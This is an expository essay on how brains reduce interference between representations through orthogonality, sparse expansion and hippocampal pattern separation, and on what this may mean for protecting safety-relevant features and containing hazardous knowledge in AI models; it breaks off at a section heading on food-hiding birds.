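# How brains keep representations from interfering, and lessons for isolating AI features

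## Interference between representations: the basic ideas

Brains and artificial neural networks both represent things as patterns of activity across many units. In a brain, the units are neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses. In an artificial network, they are numbers computed from other numbers. Most units take part in many patterns, and the connections between units carry traces of everything the network has learned. Sharing units and connections saves space and lets what a network learns about one thing carry over to similar things. It also allows interference, in which one representation disrupts another.

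Neuroscientists have found several ways that brains seem to limit the harm from interference. Some circuits recode similar inputs so that they share fewer active cells. Some populations of neurons hold different information in patterns at right angles to each other, and some memories are stored in different cells, in different branches of a cell or at different times. Interference also matters to engineers who build AI systems, because the safe behavior of a language model (a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) depends on its internal representations, and developers usually keep training the model after those have formed.

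### Patterns as vectors

The activity of four neurons can be written as a vector, a list of four numbers such as (1, 1, −1, −1). Each number is how far one neuron fires above or below its resting rate, so zero means the resting rate and a negative number means firing below it. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) described a memory trace this way, as the simultaneous activity of a whole group of neurons.

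The overlap of two patterns is their similarity. The simplest measure of it is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The pattern above has a dot product of 4 with itself, 0 with (1, −1, 1, −1), and −4 with its exact opposite. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1. For vectors of length 1, the two are equal.

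Two patterns are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, which is different from being opposite. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on networks of this kind, gives four patterns that are all orthogonal to one another: (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Four units allow at most four such directions, but a network can represent more features than it has units if their directions are only nearly orthogonal (superposition).

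A subspace is the set of all patterns you can build by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. The first two of the four patterns span one plane, and the last two span another. Every pattern in the first plane is orthogonal to every pattern in the second, even though both planes use all four neurons.

Units influence each other through weights, numbers that represent the strength of each connection. In the simplest (linear) case, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product of the incoming activities and the weights, so the unit's response to a pattern orthogonal to its weights is zero.

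### A memory in one set of weights

In the same year as Anderson, Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, worked out a memory that stores many associations on top of one another. Call the input patterns $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each of length 1, and the outputs they should evoke $y_1, y_2, \dots$. To store a pair, add to every weight the activity of its input unit times the activity of its output unit. The full table of weights is then

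$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top},$$

where the raised symbol turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a table with one entry per connection. Store two pairs whose inputs overlap by 0.6 and present the first input:

$$W x_1 = y_1 (x_1 \cdot x_1) + y_2 (x_2 \cdot x_1) = y_1 + 0.6\,y_2.$$

For example, let the inputs be $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the outputs $y_1 = (1, 0)$ and $y_2 = (0, 1)$. Given $x_1$, the memory outputs (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The extra 0.6 is crosstalk. If the inputs were orthogonal, the second term would be zero and recall would be perfect, as Kohonen showed for any number of orthogonal inputs.

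Small overlaps between patterns add up when a network stores many of them. Two random patterns of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions have an overlap that averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ in size. If a network stores 100 such patterns, each paired with an unrelated output of length 1, then recalling one output also brings in about 0.03 of each of the other 99. These contributions point in unrelated directions, so their squares add, and the total crosstalk has a length of $\sqrt{99/1000} \approx 0.3$, against a correct answer of length 1. At 1,000 pairs, the noise is as large as the answer. Anderson derived the general rule that noise power grows with the number of stored traces and shrinks with the number of connections each neuron receives.

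Random patterns are a favorable case, though. Similar inputs, such as two parking spots in the same garage or two requests that differ by one word, tend to produce patterns that overlap by far more than 0.03.

Overlap is also useful. Kohonen stored patterns of 140 elements in a simulated memory with 4,000 randomly placed connections, and got most of a pattern back from a key that only resembled it, because the key overlapped with the stored pattern. A memory that responded only to exact copies would avoid crosstalk but could not generalize.

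### Crosstalk and overwriting

Crosstalk occurs at readout, when the weights are fixed and the response to one pattern is mixed with the response to another. Overwriting occurs during learning, when changing the weights for one pattern alters the response to another.

To see the difference with the same two patterns, suppose the memory holds only the first pair and then learns the second by an error-correcting rule, which compares the output with the target and changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input activity. Before this training, $x_2$ produces $0.6\,y_1$, so the error is $y_2 - 0.6\,y_1$. One full correction makes the response to $x_2$ exactly $y_2$. According to *Learning in PDP Models*, it also changes the response to any other input by the error times the overlap, here 0.6. The response to $x_1$ therefore changes from $y_1$ to $0.64\,y_1 + 0.6\,y_2$, losing more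 than a third of the old answer and gaining part of the new one.

Both pairs can still be stored perfectly when their inputs overlap by 0.6. If training keeps alternating between them, the error-correcting rule settles on weights that give exactly the right output for both. This requires the inputs to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Training can therefore remove crosstalk between known patterns without making them orthogonal, as long as it continues to include the old pairs. If the old pairs are dropped, learning new ones can still overwrite them.

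### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed how severe overwriting can be in a standard network trained by backpropagation, a method that extends error correction to networks with intermediate layers. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network first mastered the 17 addition facts that involve a one, then began training on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new facts, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more rounds and to zero by round 15.

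People do not forget this abruptly. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of this task on their network, its memory of the old pairs collapsed again.

French attributed the collapse to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalize, and in particular to overlap between patterns in the intermediate layers. Networks that fail every test on old material can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so some of what they learned remains. In domains with a lot of regular structure, a network that first trains on a random sample of the domain may show no catastrophic interference afterwards. Animals can also show severe interference. Rats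 that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as if they had never learned it, but rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them.

The 1989 result does not automatically apply to today's language models, because they start from enormous and varied training. But small models still forget earlier tasks when they are trained on one task after another. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with two million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) four simple tasks in turn, including addition and digit sorting. Learning each new task destroyed the model's ability to do the earlier ones. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated. This remedy, called replay, is limited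 by the model's capacity. A small model already near capacity could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

The losses look milder for larger models in ordinary use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and further training. It counted the questions a model got right before the further training and wrong after it, with a correction for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less.

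It is also less clear now than in French's day that overlap across the whole network causes forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found forgetting mainly in the output weights for words and word fragments that are rare in the new data. Changing one training setting for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. The training method may also matter. In one three-billion-parameter model, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that imitating example answers damaged existing circuits more than reinforcement learning (training by reward) did. Harmon and colleagues, however, saw similar forgetting from both methods.

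### Three ways of being separate

"Separate" can mean that two representations use different units, that they lie in orthogonal directions within the same units, or that training is allowed to change the weights of one but not those of the other. Two representations can easily be separate in one of these senses but not in another.

Patterns that use different units are always orthogonal, but orthogonal patterns can share units. With two units, for example, the patterns (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) are orthogonal, and each uses both units. If the second unit is destroyed, both patterns become (0.7, 0), and nothing downstream can distinguish them. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also orthogonal, but they use different units, so losing the second unit leaves (1, 0) unchanged.

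Orthogonal patterns can also share the same weights. In a linear layer, training on (0.7, −0.7) can change every weight without changing the response to (0.7, 0.7), because the overlap between the two patterns is zero. This protection depends on the layer being linear. Many artificial units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, which changes (0.7, −0.7) to (0.7, 0) and raises its cosine with (0.7, 0.7) from 0 to 0.7.

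A trainer can protect one representation by freezing the weights that serve it and training the rest. But if training changes earlier layers, the frozen weights receive unfamiliar input from them. Freezing also doesn't reduce crosstalk between patterns that already overlap.

### Safeguards and hazards

A safety-critical representation is one that safe behavior depends on. It may be a safeguard, such as a model's recognition that a request is harmful, or a hazard, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Isolation has a different purpose in each case.

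Protection keeps a safeguard intact while the rest of the network trains. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on its clinical notes, which means training the finished model further on this smaller dataset. Protection has worked if the model still recognizes a request for help poisoning someone as harmful. Marek and colleagues list safety and alignment behavior among the things that fine-tuning can degrade.

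Containment keeps hazardous knowledge in known parameters so that developers can remove it. Suppose a developer uses one block of parameters to hold what a model learns about making viruses more dangerous, then deletes that block before release. Containment has worked if the model loses that knowledge but keeps its knowledge of ordinary biology.

Orthogonal directions might be enough for protection. They are not enough for containment by deletion, since a shared unit takes both patterns with it.

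### From brains to AI safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), is the fullest attempt to draw on the brain for AI safety. It assesses eight proposals, ranging from detailed simulations of brains to fine-tuning AI systems on brain recordings, but separating representations is not among them. The closest it comes is in its chapter on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. The chapter notes that artificial networks seem to hold more tangled and dense representations than brains do, and it recommends building modular and sparse models. The aim is to make networks easier to understand, not to keep one representation from damaging another.

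Mineault and colleagues favor copying only some features of the brain, because humans wage war and can be manipulated. One of them makes the same argument for a wider public in an essay for The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, and concedes that scientists still poorly understand many of the relevant abilities. Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* instead gives inborn reflexes and drives a central place. In *At the Interface of AI Safety and Neuroscience*, Burns presents associative memory, the family of models that includes Kohonen's, as a tool for interpreting the transformer networks behind most language models.

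The case for borrowing the brain's ways of separating things needs five premises:

1. Brains separate representations that would otherwise overlap.
2. The separation reduces interference.
3. Artificial networks face a similar problem.
4. Developers can identify safety-critical representations and separate them from the rest.
5. Separating them would make AI systems safer.

The second premise does not follow from the first, because separate patterns might accompany good memory without causing it. Only experiments that disturb the separation can show whether it contributes to good memory. The fifth does not follow from the fourth, because a model could keep its detector of harmful requests intact but stop acting on it. The last three premises could hold even if the first two were false. Engineers would then have good reason to isolate safeguards and hazards, but no particular reason to base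 their methods on the brain.

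## Pattern separation by expansion and sparse firing

Similar inputs tend to interfere most, because their patterns overlap most. A circuit performs pattern separation if its responses to two inputs are less similar than the inputs were. Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, write the condition as

$$S_{\text{out}} < S_{\text{in}},$$

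where $S$ is the same measure of similarity on both sides. The choice of measure matters. Of the six that Saini and Narayanan tried, four, including the cosine, also changed with the average firing rate. By such a measure, a circuit might seem to separate patterns when it had only changed how much its cells fire. They settled on correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each pattern's own average.

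Sparse firing does not guarantee pattern separation, since the same few cells might fire for every input. Making cells less correlated with one another does not guarantee it either, because rotating the whole space of activity can remove those correlations without changing the angle between any two patterns. An animal can learn to tell two stimuli apart even if their patterns overlap, as can an error-correcting rule, so a good score on a discrimination test does not prove that a circuit separated the patterns.

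### Fan-out and threshold

David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) gave the classic account of how a circuit could separate patterns. Both wrote about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps correct movements. Mossy fibers carry its inputs to a much larger number of small neurons called granule cells. Each granule cell receives only two to seven inputs, according to *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017). Marr and Albus envisioned fewer than 5% of granule cells firing at a time. Learning changes the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex.

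In 1971 Marr also published a theory of memory storage in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to remember events. Later theorists proposed that pattern separation happens in its first stage, the dentate gyrus, which has several times as many cells as the area that feeds it.

The mechanism is the same in both places. Inputs fan out to many more cells, and each cell adds up a small sample of them. Inhibitory neurons suppress these cells, so a cell fires only when its total is large. As a result, few cells fire for any one input pattern, and similar patterns share fewer of them. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) gives an idealized version that multiplies an input of $d$ numbers by a random table of weights to get $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and keeps only the positions of the $k$ largest.

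Suppose two input patterns each average zero and have a correlation of 0.8. They connect to many cells through random weights that also average zero. Let $u$ and $v$ be the totals that a cell receives from the first and second inputs, measured in standard deviations. Across the cells, $u$ and $v$ follow a bivariate normal distribution (two linked bell curves) with the same correlation of 0.8, so random expansion alone does not separate the patterns.

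The threshold separates the two inputs. If 5% of the cells fire, a cell needs a total above 1.64 to fire. A cell with $u = 2$ fires for the first input, but its expected total for the second is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, just below the threshold, so it stays silent slightly more often than it fires. If half the cells fire, the threshold is zero, and the same cell almost always fires for both inputs.

The fraction of active cells that the two inputs have in common is the probability that $v$ exceeds the threshold given that $u$ does. For a threshold of zero, this is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(0.8)/\pi$, or about 0.80. The other rows below come from numerical integration.

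| Cells that fire | Active cells in common | In common for unrelated inputs | Correlation of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 38% | 1% | 0.37 |

The second column indicates how much learning about one input would overwrite the memory of another, if learning changes the outgoing connections of whichever cells are active. Learning about the second input alters four fifths of the connections that hold the first memory at 50% firing, and about half at 5% firing. But the column exaggerates the benefit of sparse firing, because even unrelated inputs share half their active cells when half the cells fire. The correlation corrects for this chance overlap. It falls from 0.8 to 0.59 with the threshold at the midpoint (50% firing), and cutting activity to 5% lowers it by only another 0.12.

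### Limits of expansion and sparseness

This calculation does not depend on the number of cells. If there are 100 cells and 5% fire, only five are active, and the number in common might be one or four by chance. With 100,000 cells, the shared fraction will be close to half every time. Adding more cells hardly changes the overlap, but it gives downstream neurons more combinations of inputs to learn from. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) showed that this benefit is also limited, because when the input layer has few dimensions, the expanded patterns for different stimuli still overlap.

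A high threshold also separates patterns that should stay similar. Two sniffs of the same odor never produce exactly the same activity. If their patterns correlate at 0.95, they share 90% of their active cells when half the cells fire, but only 74% when 5% do. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that random expansion amplifies noise, and does so more as firing gets sparser. Replacing the random connections with ones that reflected how the inputs cluster reduced both the noise and the remaining overlap.

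Sparse firing may not be the main source of pattern separation. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues modeled a ball of cerebellum 80 micrometers across, with about 180 mossy-fiber endings and 480 granule cells. They measured how fast a simple classifier learned to sort patterns into random classes, either from the granule cells or directly from the mossy fibers. With two to five inputs per granule cell, learning from the granule cells was up to eight times as fast as learning from the mossy fibers. With 16 inputs per cell, it could be slower, because cells that sample many of the same fibers respond alike.

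Firing was about equally sparse with either wiring, so sparseness could not explain the difference. To isolate the effect of correlations between cells, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues shuffled the granule cells' activity until the cells were exactly as correlated as the mossy fibers, leaving firing rates and sparseness unchanged. Correlations slowed learning by up to 20 times in the worst networks. In networks with few inputs per cell, the threshold removed some of the correlation in the input, which made learning up to four times as fast. Raising the threshold too far lost information.

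A 2017 mathematical analysis by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also favored a small number of inputs per cell. Work of this kind usually measures how well a system can sort random inputs into categories. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* argues that the best code depends on the task. Sorting random inputs leaves nothing to generalize, so it favors separation more than most of what an animal has to learn.

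### A causal test in fruit flies

None of this modeling shows that an animal's memory depends on separation. The best direct test comes from the fruit fly. Projection neurons, many of which respond to most odors, carry odor signals to the fly's mushroom body, a center for learning. There they connect to Kenyon cells, which are far more selective, with only about 5–10% responding to any given odor. The fly stores its odor memories mainly in these cells.

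Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, traced much of this sparseness to a single large inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain, the APL neuron. Kenyon cells excite it, and it inhibits them in return. The researchers blocked it with a gene that stops a neuron from passing on signals at 32 °C but not at 21 °C. A genetic trick switched this gene on at random in neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons. The flies were otherwise genetically the same, so those with neither neuron affected could serve as controls.

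Each fly smelled one odor while receiving electric shocks. Five minutes later, it could choose between that odor and another. The researchers dissected all 694 flies afterwards to see which APL neurons had the gene switched on. The main comparison, between flies with the gene on in neither APL neuron and flies with it on in both, used 265 flies in groups of 16 to 55.

In both tasks, the punished odor was a 4:1 mixture of two fruity-smelling chemicals. The alternative in the hard task was the same two chemicals mixed 1:4. In the easy task, it was δ-decalactone, an odor that barely activates the fly's smell receptors. Blocking the APL neurons made the Kenyon cells' responses to the two mixtures denser and more alike, and the flies became worse at telling the mixtures apart (P = 0.0012 for the combined effect of heat and the gene). They did as well as the controls on the easy task, and the difference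 between the tasks was statistically significant (P = 0.009).

This is good evidence that overlap impairs memory and that density itself matters less. The code for the punished mixture became denser in both tasks, but performance fell only in the task where the two odors' patterns also became more similar. The block may still have had some other effect that matters only for similar odors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a definitive test would have to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different degrees of overlap, which was not possible at the time.

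Partly reducing the APL neuron's production of GABA, the chemical it uses to inhibit other cells, has different effects. Some earlier studies that did this found that flies learned better. When Lin and colleagues did the same, Kenyon cells responded slightly more strongly, but their codes stayed as sparse as before. A modest rise in activity may strengthen a memory without merging it with others.

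*Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that the APL neuron inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones, and suggests that one neuron could therefore work as several semi-independent inhibitors. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) found in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* that the APL neuron also evens out activity where the Kenyon cells receive their input.

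### Recordings and wiring in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, where the theory began, has given more mixed results. When researchers first imaged large numbers of granule cells in behaving animals, they saw more activity than Marr and Albus had envisioned. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* describes an experiment in which about 20% of the imaged cells were active while mice pushed a lever and about 25% around the time of the reward. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues note that 50–66% were active in other recordings, but add that the fluorescent indicator in those experiments responds slowly, so cells that fired at different moments may appear active together. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes dense and redundant granule-cell activity during several behaviors.

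Dense firing is evidence against the theory's claim about sparse firing more than its claim about expansion. In simulations by Cayco-Gajic and colleagues, the granule layer sped up learning even when many of its cells fired. Lanore and colleagues (2021) supported expansion more directly by recording from hundreds of granule-cell axons in awake mice and finding that the activity varied along many dimensions.

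A newer experiment found no expansion. In *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026) imaged granule cells together with neurons in the premotor cortex, which sends the cerebellum signals about planned movements, while animals learned two skills with a shared rhythm. The granule cells kept the cortex's low-dimensional code for each skill. They separated the skills by turning the two codes in different directions, which preserves the structure within each code and so may help the animal generalize. The two results may not conflict, because Lanore and colleagues recorded spontaneous behavior, which is likely to vary in more ways than a trained movement.

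*Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (Nguyen, Thomas et al., 2022) found redundant and selective connections at both the input and the output of the granule layer. As summarized in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, granule cells share mossy-fiber inputs more often than models of random wiring predict, and some fiber endings reach more granule cells than others. In the 2022 paper's simulations, the redundancy made the code more resistant to noise with almost no loss of capacity, even though shared inputs should make granule cells more alike and so reduce separation. This is a plausible answer to the noise problem that Babadi and Sompolinsky identified, though the evidence comes from simulations, not animal experiments.

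### Compression as a rival explanation

Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, propose that the brain keeps similar memories apart by lossy compression, which discards information, especially information the memories share. This is nearly the opposite of the expansion account, in which the brain separates memories by spreading them over more dimensions. Two photographs of coffee mugs, for example, share most of their content. A code that drops the shared content and keeps the shape of the handle holds less information, but the two memories also overlap less.

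Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on a common memory task, in which people look at pictures of everyday objects and later tell those pictures from similar "lures". The data covered 1,152 pairs of pictures and more than 700 people. For each pair, the researchers used artificial networks to estimate how much would be lost in compressing one picture into the other. People found the pairs with greater loss easier to tell apart. The rank correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that captured visual features and 0.09 to 0.19 for those that captured meaning. Compression could also go too far, as people tended to do worse on pictures whose compression discarded the most information for a given amount of distortion. In brain scans of 48 people, better discrimination was associated with signs of information loss and fewer dimensions in both the visual cortex and the hippocampus.

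The behavioral result is weaker support than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues calculated the loss from distances between the two pictures' representations in each network, so the finding may partly reflect that less similar pictures are easier to tell apart. Brain scans pool the activity of many thousands of neurons at each point, so they cannot show whether a sparse set of cells fired.

The two mechanisms could also work in sequence, with the visual cortex discarding irrelevant detail before the dentate gyrus spreads the rest over more cells. An expanding layer cannot recover information lost at an earlier stage, but it only needs to rearrange what it receives. The signs of compression within the hippocampus itself are harder to explain this way, and recordings from individual cells would be a better test of them.

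### Simulated interneurons and newborn cells

In models of the dentate gyrus, pattern separation depends heavily on connection strengths. Saini and Narayanan simulated 20,000 networks, each with 700 inputs, 3,600 granule cells and three other types of neuron. Every network had the same fan-out, and only the connection strengths differed. The inputs were two unrelated patterns and nine blends between them. Only 47 networks, or 0.23%, separated the patterns effectively.

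That percentage shows that fan-out alone is not enough, but it is little guide to real brains, which do not draw their connection strengths at random. The 47 successful networks also worked in different ways. Removing one type of neuron could badly damage separation in one network and have little effect in another. Saini and Narayanan think this could explain why experiments have given conflicting results about what each type does.

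Kim and Kim (2025), in *Selective inhibition in CA3*, got much better separation with a simpler model. It turned patterns of 16 binary inputs into activity among 800 granule cells, and it fully separated more than 85% of input pairs without any learning. But Kim and Kim set the connections by hand while monitoring how well the model separated patterns, so their result is compatible with the 47 in 20,000, because fan-out and inhibition can separate patterns very well when the connection strengths are right.

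Their model also limited interference during recall in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus. There, the inhibitory neurons associated with a memory learned to suppress competing memories but not that memory. This made recall more stable even when memories shared some cells, which reduced the crosstalk that separation had not prevented.

The dentate gyrus of adult rodents keeps producing granule cells, which fire easily but have few connections while they are young. Easy firing should increase the overlap between patterns and having few connections should reduce it, so earlier simulations gave conflicting results. Newborn cells improved separation in some, had no benefit in others, and blended patterns together in still others. In one pair of models by Finnegan, Becker and colleagues, newborn cells reduced interference between memories but worsened pattern separation.

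van der Meer and Grasman (2026), in *Sparse Firing and Connectivity in Neurogenesis Improve Pattern Separation and Memory*, suspected that unrealistic assumptions were to blame. One of the earlier models connected every mature granule cell to every input, whereas a real one receives input from only about 1–2% of the neurons in the area that feeds it. They built a model with more realistic neurons that both stores memories and measures separation. In their version newborn cells improved separation. They also greatly reduced interference in both directions, from old memories to new ones and from new to old. The two modeling efforts agree that newborn cells protect memories, but only in the newer one could separation be the reason.

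## The evidence that the hippocampus separates similar memories

Researchers have tested whether the hippocampus separates patterns as the models do by recording from neurons, disabling them and scanning people's brains. Separation is hard to demonstrate without measuring a circuit's input as well as its output, because if a rat's dentate gyrus responds differently in two similar rooms, its inputs may have differed just as much.

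### From the entorhinal cortex to CA3

Most information from the rest of the brain reaches the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. Its medial part carries signals about where the animal is, and its lateral part carries signals about objects and events. Both parts project to the granule cells of the dentate gyrus, which project to CA3. CA3 projects to CA1, and CA1 sends output back to the cortex.

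A rat has roughly a million granule cells on each side of its brain. Borzello, Ramirez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessments of dentate gyrus function*, estimate that there are about five granule cells for every entorhinal neuron that projects to them. Few granule cells fire at a time, though estimates vary with the method. *Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function* gives 1–2%. According to Borzello and colleagues, 2–10% of granule cells, and probably nearer 2%, have a place field in any one environment, meaning they fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Genetic labeling of recently active cells gives about 6% for a single visit.

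Inhibition keeps most granule cells quiet. Pofahl, Müller-Komorowska and colleagues (2025) found in *In Vivo Analysis of Medial Perforant Path-Evoked Excitation and Inhibition* that a puff of air on a mouse's back excited a small minority of granule cells and inhibited the rest. When they directly activated the fibers from the medial entorhinal cortex, the resulting inhibition was four times as strong as the excitation.

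Each granule cell connects to only about 15 cells in CA3, but through unusually powerful synapses (the contacts between neurons). CA3 also receives input directly from the entorhinal cortex, and its cells connect to one another. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) describes a theory in which these internal connections let CA3 retrieve a whole memory from any part of it, which is called pattern completion. Treves and Rolls had earlier proposed that the dentate gyrus imposes a distinctive new pattern on CA3 during learning, and that the direct entorhinal input later cues recall. Separation could harm recall by turning a slightly incomplete cue into the pattern for something new.

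Knierim and Neunuebel (2016) explain in *Tracking the flow of hippocampal computation* that, under this division of labor, the dentate gyrus should amplify even small differences in its input, while CA3 should shrink small differences and amplify large ones. If a lamp disappeared from a familiar room, activity would change noticeably in the dentate gyrus but hardly at all in CA3. In an entirely different room, activity would change completely in both regions.

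### Recordings from rats and mice

Leutgeb and colleagues (2007), in *Pattern separation in the dentate gyrus and CA3 of the hippocampus*, recorded neural activity in rats in an enclosure whose walls could change shape. As *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus* describes the experiment, the rats first became familiar with the enclosure's square and circular forms. The walls then changed from square to circle through five intermediate shapes, while landmarks farther away stayed the same. When the shape was one step from the square or the circle, activity changed much more in the dentate gyrus than in CA3. When the shape changed a lot, activity changed equally in both.

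In the dentate gyrus, mostly the same cells fired whatever the environment's shape, but at different rates. When the environments differed more, new groups of cells became active in CA3 but not in the dentate gyrus. *Reassessing pattern separation in the dentate gyrus* points out that the dentate result differs from the original models, in which different environments activate different cells.

Changes in firing rate still count as separation by the usual measures, even when the same cells stay active. Suppose two cells fire at 10 and 2 pulses per second in one enclosure, and at 2 and 10 in another. The two patterns have a cosine similarity of only 0.38. But neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so patterns of raw firing rates are orthogonal only if they share no active cells.

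There is also some doubt about which cells the early experiments recorded. Borzello and colleagues cite an estimate that most recordings once attributed to granule cells came from mossy cells, which receive the granule cells' output and often fire in several places. Methods that label recently active cells avoid this problem because granule cells lie in their own layer. In *Selection of distinct populations of dentate granule cells in response to inputs*, Deng, Mayford and Gage (2013) found that mice recruited a new set of granule cells in an unfamiliar environment, as the models predicted.

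The set of active granule cells changes even between visits to the same place. Borzello and colleagues report that when the visits are days apart, only about a third of the granule cells active on the first visit are active again on the second. A small overlap between the cells active in two environments is therefore weak evidence of separation until researchers compare it with the overlap between two visits to the same environment.

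The closest thing to a full test compared the dentate gyrus with its inputs. In experiments that Neunuebel, Knierim and colleagues published in 2013 and 2014, rats ran laps on a circular track with four different textures. A curtain with six landmarks surrounded it. The researchers then rotated the track counterclockwise and the landmarks clockwise, so that the two sets of cues disagreed by 45°, 90°, 135° or 180°. The results, as Knierim and Neunuebel summarize them, were as follows:

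| Region | Cues that the activity followed | Similarity to the usual pattern as the conflict grew |
|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex | Landmarks | Fell gradually |
| Lateral entorhinal cortex | Track | Weak at every angle |
| Dentate gyrus | Track, in a minority of cells | Fell at 45° and almost vanished at larger angles |
| CA3 | Track | Fell gradually |

Even at 45°, the dentate gyrus changed more than the medial entorhinal cortex. CA3 was more consistent than the inputs that could have supplied it with information about the track, which is a sign of pattern completion.

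This is the best evidence that the dentate gyrus makes patterns less similar than its inputs, but the lateral entorhinal pattern was poorly defined even in two normal sessions, so it is hard to tell how much of the dentate change came from there. Mixing two inputs that had turned in opposite directions might also have made the dentate pattern less similar to the usual one, even without expansion or sparse firing. Something like this mixing happened in CA1, where some place fields followed the track and a similar number followed the landmarks.

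Separation may also develop with experience. Borzello and colleagues describe a study of smell in which granule cells responded to several odors at first and became more selective as the animals learned which odors brought a reward. Neurons in the lateral entorhinal cortex did not become more selective.

Most of these experiments changed the place, but a memory system also has to separate different events in the same place. Demetrovich and Colgin (2026), in *Dynamics of Dentate Gyrus Place Cells and Dentate Spikes*, tested whether dentate place cells separate events this way. Five rats ran laps on a track next to a small cage, which at first held only clean bedding and later held a former cage mate, bedding that familiar rats had soiled, a fruity odor or fox urine. The rats spent longer near the cage when it held the cage mate, the soiled bedding or the fox urine, so they had noticed the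 difference. But their place cells did not significantly change where they fired or how fast, whereas all of the cells changed where they fired when the rats were in a new room.

This suggests that dentate place cells distinguish places much better than events. The study used few rats, so it could have missed modest effects, and it left out cells without a place field, some of which may respond to particular cues. Brief bursts of activity linked to input from the lateral entorhinal cortex became more frequent around social stimuli and fox urine, so the information probably reached the dentate gyrus in some form. The new room was also a large change, so we can't tell from the firing there how well these cells separate similar places.

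### Disabling the dentate gyrus

In *Dentate Gyrus NMDA Receptors Mediate Rapid Pattern Separation in the Hippocampal Network*, McHugh and colleagues (2007) bred mice whose granule cells lacked working NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen during learning. The mice learned normally to fear a place where they had received shocks. But they were worse than other mice at distinguishing two similar places, and the firing rates of their CA3 cells changed less when they moved between them.

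According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, mice with the same receptors deleted in CA3 instead had trouble finding a learned location when all but one of the surrounding cues were missing. The two results fit the theory well, because the dentate deletion impaired discrimination of similar places and the CA3 deletion impaired recall from partial cues.

The dentate result is good causal evidence that granule cells help animals tell similar places apart, but less direct evidence for the mechanism Marr proposed. The deletion impaired the granule cells' ability to learn, but in the simplest models, expansion and a high threshold separate patterns without learning. The granule cells may have to learn which differences matter, as the smell experiment also suggests.

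Damage to the dentate gyrus can affect firing patterns in CA3 as well. Borzello and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats used visual patterns to decide where to go. When the researchers made the visual patterns more ambiguous, CA3 place cells fired in orthogonal patterns in healthy rats, but not in rats with dentate damage. This is stronger evidence than a poor score on a memory test because the experiment measured the activity patterns themselves.

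Poor scores can have causes other than a failure of pattern separation. In one experiment, rats with dentate damage could still tell odors apart and contexts apart, but had trouble learning which odor brought a reward in which context. They may have had trouble linking the odor to the context. Some researchers regard this kind of binding as a main function of the dentate gyrus, which doesn't rule out pattern separation.

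Treves and Rolls's theory also predicts that recalling a stored memory does not require the dentate gyrus. Some experiments that disabled the dentate gyrus found problems only with learning, but others found problems with recall too.

### Birds that hide food

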